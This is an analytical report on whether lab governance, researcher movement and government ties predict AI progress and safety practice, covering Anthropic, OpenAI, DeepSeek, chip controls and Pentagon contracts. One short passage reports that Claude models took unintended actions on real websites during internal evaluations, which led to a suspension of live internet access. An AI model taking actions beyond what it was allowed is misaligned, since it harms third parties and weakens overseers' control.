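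The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, even though their governance structures differ. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI a foundation, Google DeepMind a parent company and Meta a controlling founder. A forecaster who relied on these structures would have expected Anthropic to keep its pledge longer than its rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

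Counting retreats is unfair to labs that promised more, because DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework to retreat from. Labs' practice may also have held up better than their promises. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and waited until June 2026 to release a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's trust and board let that release go ahead, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

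### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cite its abandoned promise to pause.

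Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible because the institute's panel grades against absolute standards, so even the top-ranked company can be unsafe. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, with a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The statement is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's structure has made it less careful than other labs, and a count of signatures doesn't measure safety practice.

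When Anthropic changed the policy, it argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would support a slowdown if other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants anything that slows development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI.

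The argument that pausing alone does no good may be right, but it makes the trust less useful for forecasting. Trustees who accept it will have no reason to use their power against the managers until competitors have agreed to stop, so in a race they will behave much like ordinary directors. The critics reply that a company with a special duty to humanity was supposed to act differently in that situation. Some of the disagreement is over whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did, which nobody has tested.

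### Founders, competition, law and money

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and they then chose an unusual governance structure for their new company that includes a trust. If the same people would have tested their models carefully under any charter, the trust is only evidence of what they cared about. In that case, a forecaster could still use the trust to help rank labs, but copying it would not make another lab careful.

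Musk is a difficult case for this explanation. He warned about the dangers of AI when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Yet xAI got an F, and the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. CNBC later reported that xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk could do that quietly because he controlled the company, whereas two attorneys general were an obstacle when OpenAI wanted to reduce its non-profit's role. So some structures seem easier for a founder to abandon than others, even when the founders began with similar fears.

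Competition best explains how labs' safety practices have changed over time. Four labs, each with a different governance structure, weakened their safety pledges, and OpenAI's policy now includes a competitor's behaviour as a reason for OpenAI to change its own. But competition cannot explain the lasting differences between labs, since Anthropic and xAI sell similar products to similar customers and remain about two points apart on a 4.3-point scale.

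Law has had its clearest effect on the documents labs publish. As the deadlines in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks. Having a framework is now weaker evidence of how a lab is governed than it was in 2023, when writing one was voluntary. The panel found that many frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also ranked Mistral, Europe's best-known lab, last despite European law. In Fortune (2025), Tegmark blamed the previous winter's low grades on a lack of regulation, but that would not explain Mistral's position.

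Money and capability fit the ranking as well as any of these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also make the strongest public models. A lab with strong models has more dangerous abilities to test for, and its revenue pays for the testing. A forecaster who knew nothing about trusts and foundations but assumed that the most capable labs would do the most testing would have named the same top three. That forecaster would also have expected Google DeepMind to do about as well as OpenAI on risk assessment, while a forecaster relying on structure would not have.

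Meta and xAI were each controlled by one founder throughout, so comparing them holds governance structure roughly constant. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of the change was in disclosure, because Meta had published a more detailed framework and xAI had, for the first time, failed to return the institute's survey. Founder control alone could not have predicted these opposite changes. It may mean that practice depends on one person's priorities, which would make such labs harder to predict.

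Copying the winter ranking would have predicted the summer ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 among the eight companies that appear in both. As with national adoption figures, a forecast based on institutions has to beat that baseline to be useful. Governance structure could not have improved the forecast here, because only companies below the top three changed rank, and none of them has a trust or foundation that appoints its directors.

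### How little nine companies can show

If structure had no connection with safety practice, the chance that the two labs with a mission-bound body over their boards would still take the first two places among nine is 1 in 36, or 2.8 percent. That would count as significant by the usual social science threshold of 5 percent.

The result is fragile because OpenAI is only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, less than a step between neighbouring letter grades. If they swapped places, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the theory would double to 5.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the companies are independent, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took ideas about governance with them, so the two companies may amount to one case. The same arithmetic supports the rival theory about capability even more strongly, because the chance that three labs picked in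 advance would take the top three places is 1 in 84. No statistical method can separate at least four overlapping explanations using only nine companies.

Accounts from staff could show how companies make decisions in practice, but researchers have collected few from some important companies. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work, and only nine included participants from Asia, so the studies provide little evidence about DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The interview studies were also small, averaging 27 participants.

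Tracking each lab as its structure changes would be more informative than grading more companies once. A researcher could record how many days outside testers had with each model, what they found, and whether the lab delayed the release as a result, then compare the records from before and after a change in control. Anthropic's listing is a good opportunity for this because it gave the founders far more formal power while leaving the same people in charge. If testing stays the same over the next few models, the people probably matter more than the charter.

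According to Lichtenberg, the prospectus also provides for the founders' special share to lapse once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. According to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, making it hard for new shareholders to take over quickly. Forecasters can already record how they expect Anthropic's testing to change when the founders are gone, though it may be many years before they can check their predictions.

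## Does the movement of AI researchers predict where AI work and safety work go?

Counts of where researchers work gave some early warning that China would catch up in AI. Resignations of safety staff have predicted labs' safety practices less well, because labs have weakened their promises both with and without such resignations.

Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret because people move to places they expect to do well. When a lab hires many good engineers and then succeeds, the engineers may have caused the success or merely foreseen it. Economists get around this by studying moves caused by something unrelated to those expectations, such as a mistake in a law.

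### Contracts that stop people from leaving

A non-compete clause is an employee's promise not to work for a rival for a time, typically one or two years, after leaving. Michigan had banned such clauses since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed a group of old antitrust laws and, apparently by accident, repealed the ban with them. The legislature's analysis of the bill never mentions non-competes. A Michigan lawyer later recalled, "We were not even thinking about noncompete language."

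Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that went on restricting the clauses. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so two successive patents with different owners suggest a change of job. The design is known as difference-in-differences:

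effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the states equally, such as a national boom. In the published version, job changes in Michigan fell by 8.1 percent relative to the other states, as Marx and Fleming report in *Non-compete Agreements*. Inventors were changing jobs more often everywhere, but the increase was smaller in Michigan, so a forecaster who looked at Michigan alone would have missed the effect.

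The law also led inventors to leave Michigan. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that their relative risk of moving to a state that did not enforce non-competes was 1.35 after the change, compared with 0.68 for inventors in the other states. The effect was strongest among Michigan inventors whose work had the most impact.

Companies seldom had to sue to enforce non-competes. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the industry, though no former employer had taken any of them to court.

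California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, and in 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this helped create Silicon Valley. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischmann and Rebitzer, 2005) found that college-educated men in California's computer clusters changed jobs more often than their counterparts in other states. Californians in other industries did not, although they should have if the law had the same effect in every industry. The study could not rule out local culture as the cause. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) used changes in several states' laws to show that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, most of all for the most novel patents.

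Most leading American labs are in California, so this law can't explain the differences between them. Google DeepMind would be a better test. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its British staff had non-competes of up to a year, which a Californian court would not enforce.

### The chemists who fled Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and many went to the United States. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares patenting by American inventors in the émigré chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

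Moser and her colleagues also tested whether the émigrés had chosen fields that were already growing in America. They predicted the émigrés' fields from those in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, because American demand could hardly have influenced whom the Nazis dismissed. The increase in patenting was still substantial. A forecaster in 1933 could have drawn up the same list of fields and predicted that they would grow in America, but not by how much.

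Most of the growth came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields. American inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. A count of arrivals would therefore have understated the émigrés' influence.

### Where top AI researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo traced authors who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. After MacroPolo closed, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, repeated the exercise with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). "Chinese-trained" means the author's first degree is from China.

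| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-trained | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all authors who both trained and work in China, which rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. About half of that rise came from Chinese-trained authors staying in China more often, and the rest came from their making up a larger share of all authors, which has nothing to do with mobility.

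The tracker also identifies talent by accepted papers, so if Chinese universities publish more good papers, China's share of "talent" rises even when nobody moves. It leaves out labs that keep their best work secret. Other definitions of talent give very different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, while 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites a count by the research company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

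The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States each year has fallen much faster than the number working there. Stanford HAI reports that the inflow has dropped 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year alone, which implies that it had fallen about 45 percent before then. But when Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese researchers who worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, they found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The researchers already there matter most for a forecast of next year, but the inflow matters more over ten years.

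Ma and Yang write that more Chinese researchers are staying home, probably because China's AI industry is booming and American visa rules are tighter. A 2020 order by President Trump keeps out many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. In September 2025, Trump added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, when the applicant is abroad.

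China has also discouraged travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. No one has separated the effect of these rules from the effect of better jobs in China.

### Did the numbers forecast China's rise?

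In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, which briefly matched the best American model the following month, according to Stanford HAI. By March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7 percent.

MacroPolo published its 2022 figures in March 2024, about ten months before R1 (MIT Technology Review, 2024). Chinese institutions' share of authors had more than doubled in three years, and more researchers were staying in their home countries. Someone could have inferred that Chinese labs would soon come close to the frontier. But the Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent, stressed that the United States was still the top destination, and it gave no date or probability for China catching up, so there is no forecast to score.

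Forecasts based on the tracker's figures can at least be tested against its next edition. MacroPolo originally gave the 2022 shares as 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. A straight line through those and the 2019 figures predicts 25 percent for the United States and 45 percent for China in 2025. The line missed China's share by 4 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed it by 13. For the United States, the line did slightly worse than a forecast of no change, missing by 9 points rather than 8.

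*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) calls DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator", but it was published in April 2025, three months after R1, too late to count as a forecast. Of 201 DeepSeek authors with known careers, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers two more papers and reports a similar result, with 145 of 271 authors trained and employed entirely in China.

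Zegart and Johnston may overstate DeepSeek authors' American ties. They took career histories from an automated database, which lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers. That suggests the database has merged some people who share a name. The study also has no comparison group. If authors at a less successful Chinese lab were just as likely to have stayed in China, training in China would not explain why DeepSeek did well.

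National counts can also hide the influence of a single researcher. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to work for Chinese institutions, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best models that anyone can download. A forecast that nine in ten would stay in America would have been almost exactly right, but it would not have helped anyone predict Moonshot.

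### Do researchers follow money and computing power?

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen sharply, despite the country's lead in private AI investment. That investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison leaves out Chinese state funding, but that is unlikely to close so large a gap, so visa rules and opportunities at home probably also influence where researchers go.

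Most researchers seem to move after the jobs appear. Sheehan and Zhuang write that people in China had few chances to work at the frontier of AI five or ten years ago, but that Chinese companies and universities now offer them. Founders sometimes move first. Yang went back to China in 2023, and his company, Moonshot, then raised more than a billion dollars despite American limits on the chips it could buy.

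The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic's revenue then grew and its models improved very quickly, so a forecaster who expected this from these figures would have been right. Part of the eightfold ratio may only reflect that Anthropic was smaller and growing fast.

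In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to buy the same advantage by offering some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million to join a new superintelligence lab. According to 凤凰网, a leaked list showed that half of the original team came from China. A forecaster who relied on the number of famous hires would have expected Meta's models to match the leading models by late 2026, but they did not.

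### When safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. He went to Anthropic to do similar work. In August the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI had left.

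Under OpenAI's exit contracts, until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them. Without those terms, outsiders might have heard complaints sooner. A lab's lack of public critics is weak evidence of good practice if former staff could lose money by criticising it.

Resignations gave a clear warning at only one of the four AI labs that weakened their safety commitments. After the 2024 resignations at OpenAI, the company loosened its safety framework in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that testers had days to examine a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. Someone judging by these departures would probably have expected Anthropic, which hired several of the people who left, to keep its promises, but it gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026.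 Mrinank Sharma, a prominent safety researcher, had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, but there had been no wave of resignations like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges without one.

Researchers' moves are also a weak guide to how a lab compares with its rivals, since OpenAI still scored slightly above Anthropic on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

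### Do departures warn of weaker practice or cause it?

Leike's account favours the first reading, because the shortage of computing power he described began before he resigned, and outsiders learned of it when he left. Losing so many experienced people could also have made OpenAI less careful, but its managers chose to break up the team instead of replacing its leaders. The 2025 changes fit both readings, since they would look the same whether the staff who left had foreseen them or had been the last people able to prevent them.

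Economists could separate the two by studying departures that have nothing to do with safety, as they did with Michigan's law and the German dismissals. The H-1B visa lottery forces some researchers to leave the country largely at random, so a study could compare safety teams that lost a member this way with similar teams that did not. The teams are small, so the study would need staff records from several labs.

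The resignations of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years, and 100 million people saw his posts warning about the technology, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite agreeing with Coxon, so a count of resignations is a poor measure of how worried a lab's staff are.

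On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At least one incident dated from July, so Coxon's departure can't have caused it. Anthropic's practice on internet access became stricter after he left, though the company was also under unusual public scrutiny.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The institute's grades can't yet be used to judge who is right, because the latest ones rest on evidence gathered by June. Robinson's departure could also affect the reports themselves, so if they become thinner, outsiders will struggle to tell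 whether OpenAI's testing got worse or only its reporting.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice depends partly on whether safety staff are what keeps the labs careful. If they are, a mass departure would make the labs more dangerous unless it also slowed them down. If departures only reveal what is already happening, people who follow Bengio's advice inform the public with little loss of safety.

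The appeal also makes later resignations harder to use in a forecast, because someone who leaves now may have seen something alarming inside the lab or may have found Bengio persuasive. A resignation is stronger evidence of a problem at the lab when the person describes something specific, such as a test that managers skipped.

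## Do ties between governments and AI companies predict how AI is deployed?

Ties between governments and AI companies predict some kinds of deployment, especially by police and armed forces. They predict oversight poorly, because a government can be a lab's customer, its regulator and its opponent in court in the same year. Unlike the other ties, control over chips can change how capable a country's models become.

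### Four kinds of tie

| Tie | Example | Possible effect on deployment | Possible effect on safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Police buy facial recognition | Brings a company revenue, data and users | The buyer can ask for more testing or for fewer restrictions |
| Funding and ownership | The US government owns part of Intel | Pays for projects that private investors avoid | An owner may hesitate to impose costly rules on its own company |
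| Movement of personnel | Executives become officials | Officials know what the products can do | Officials may share the industry's view of the risks |
| Control over inputs | The US limits chip exports | Affects who can train and run large models | A government can withhold chips from a careless lab |

Since each tie could make labs either more careful or less, a forecaster can't just count them.

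### Police data and commercial software

The best causal evidence comes from China's facial recognition industry. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that work for the police also make more software for shops and other private customers. Police work could reduce a company's commercial output by taking up its engineers' time, or increase it, because police video is valuable training data and companies can reuse the algorithms they train on it.

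The three economists identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one contract. To measure output, they counted the software products each company had registered with a government ministry. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer, with a median accuracy of 72 percent.

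Better companies win more contracts, so comparing winners with losers would be misleading. The economists instead compared companies that had all won police contracts, but in places with different amounts of video. They called a contract "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They used difference-in-differences, as in the study of Michigan inventors, subtracting the change in output after a first data-scarce contract from the change after a first data-rich one. They also adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes.

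Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released an estimated 1.9 more commercial products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 20.2 percent on their earlier output. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9. They had also released 2.9 more government products, so police work had not crowded out commercial work.

Commercial output also rose after data-scarce contracts, by 5.8 products, compared with 7.7 after data-rich ones. The extra data accounts for about a quarter of the rise among companies with data-rich contracts. Some of the rest may be growth that successful companies would have had anyway.

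Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the other companies, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, left out contracts from a company's home province, or controlled for the value of the contract and local income. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggests that companies don't have to choose between government and commercial customers, because one algorithm can serve both.

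The study counts products but doesn't measure their quality or sales. It also covers an industry in which the state holds data that companies can't easily get elsewhere. Labs don't need a government contract to collect most of the text they train language models on, so defence contracts may not help them in the same way. Medical scans are more like the data in the study. If the public insurer in country B let a company train on its patients' X-rays, the company might build a better model for hospitals everywhere, even if B's payment rule kept hospitals there from using it.

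### Why police buy more AI

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest.

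Something else, such as a changing local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the study used weather to predict when unrest would occur, since thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest but is unlikely to change police budgets directly. This method gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. In areas where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. AI purchases by banks, schools and other public bodies outside the police had no clear effect of this kind, so general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result.

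Companies benefited as well. Two years after winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more products, roughly half of them commercial. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

The size of the commercial gain is less certain. The estimate was 5.5 products when the comparison was with companies that won other government contracts in similarly restless areas. It fell to 2.0, too small to distinguish from zero, after controls for company size and contract value. The weather-based estimate was smaller but clearer, at 1.6. Controlling for contract value may hide part of the real effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company.

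A forecaster could have used unrest to predict police purchases three months ahead, although nobody has published an out-of-sample test. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's AI industry depends mainly on repression, and their data end before language models became widely used.

### How quickly did the American military adopt AI?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced deals worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal where staff could use Google's Gemini. By July 2026 the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the department's roughly three million military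 and civilian workers, though some may have logged in only once.

Other products took longer. The department had planned to add xAI's Grok in early 2026, and OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join the portal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that both became available only around the beginning of September. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department approved ChatGPT after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work.

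Google, OpenAI and xAI had contracts with the same maximum value, so contract size could not have predicted which product would arrive first. A forecaster could have correctly inferred from the contracts that the military would use all three companies' products. Predicting the dates would also have required knowing how long security approval takes, which is a matter of regulatory capacity inside the military.

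### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

The fourth company, Anthropic, was out within eight months. The military had used Claude in its operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

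In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump and Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

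Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law.

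ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the department's view that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling was still in effect at the time, and Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

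A forecaster who measured state-industry ties by contract value in July 2025 would have given all four labs the same score. Anthropic's published terms of use would have been a better warning, because they set limits the government might reject. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. Its annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, so the contract's full value was at most 1.4 percent of a year's sales. The ban on business with defence contractors was a much larger threat.

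Anthropic kept growing commercially and listed on the stock market in November despite its exclusion from the military. Its refusal also did not keep AI out of classified military work. OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the department's classified network within hours of the deadline.

The dispute shows that a large customer can push labs to restrict their models less. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes documents suggesting that the department asked OpenAI for fewer restrictions too. A request doesn't prove that OpenAI built the system, and outsiders have little chance to check. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) could describe the military's dealings with the four labs only because his publication, The Intercept, had sued for the records.

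### Do close ties weaken oversight?

Ownership is the tie that most obviously gives a government a reason to go easy on a company, but the size of a stake is a poor measure of control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In China, a state-backed investor took only 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary in 2021 but got one of its three board seats.

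The US government also has a financial interest in chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent. The government now earns money from exports that it restricts for security reasons, which gives it a reason to permit more of them.

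People also move between government and AI companies. The technology investor David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI in 2025, and that June the Army Reserve commissioned four current or former executives of companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The timing is consistent with company influence, but Trump already favoured less regulation. Companies had less success in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules.

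Other parts of the government have been stricter. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so supplying the military did not protect OpenAI from investigation. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June, while the company was already fighting the military in court. Forecasters should ask which agency a company deals with, because a military that wants fewer refusals and a consumer regulator looking for deception will put opposite pressures on the same lab.

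The military doesn't seem to choose its AI suppliers by their safety record. xAI won its contract within about a week of Grok posting antisemitic messages, and it later got an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic, the one supplier the military excluded, had the highest grade. Four suppliers are too few to show that safer labs generally lose government work, but this case is evidence against expecting governments to favor safer labs when they buy AI.

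### Chip controls as a forecasting test

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI and the equipment for making them. Supporters expected a large effect. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called his analysis *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that models smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He added that if the controls kept China from getting that many, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have such models, at least for a time.

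Critics thought the controls would mainly encourage China to make its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. Amodei and Huang both had a commercial interest, since Amodei competes with Chinese labs and Huang wants to sell them chips.

The measured gap has stayed small.

| Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, by Epoch AI's capability index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
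| March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, by Stanford HAI | 2.7 percent |
| October 2026 | Best downloadable models and the frontier in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Best Chinese downloadable model and best public closed models, by Sebastian Raschka | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rows use different methods, so they don't establish a steady trend. They also leave out models that American labs have not released, and including those would make the gap larger.

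A gap in months can shrink without Chinese models catching up much in ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier follows METR's time horizons. When horizons doubled every seven months, a lab seven months behind had half the leader's horizon. If they double every four months, a lab three months behind still has only about 59 percent of it.

Chip export controls haven't cut China off from advanced AI, but they may still have had an effect. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money.

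The controls also had large gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and the US government did not restrict until 2023. Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Some of the shortage was also the Chinese government's choice. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that regulators had told large Chinese companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

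Here an institution may change the capability trend, so for Chinese models the formula for combining the two kinds of forecast uses P(c | chip policy) instead of P(c), the probability of each capability level. A trend line fitted to Chinese models since 2023 already includes the effect of the chip controls, so extending it assumes that the controls, and the ways around them, will stay much the same.

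### Distillation and rented chips

Chinese labs may also have stayed close by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the stronger models' outputs. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

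The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November, citing one unnamed US official, that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls may be holding back China's own research more than the small gap suggests, and Chinese labs would find it hard to overtake the models they were copying.

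If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should be further behind on abilities that American labs have kept private, because nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs. The larger gap in cybersecurity, where labs have withheld some of their strongest models, fits this prediction. But Epoch AI and Raschka used different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence.

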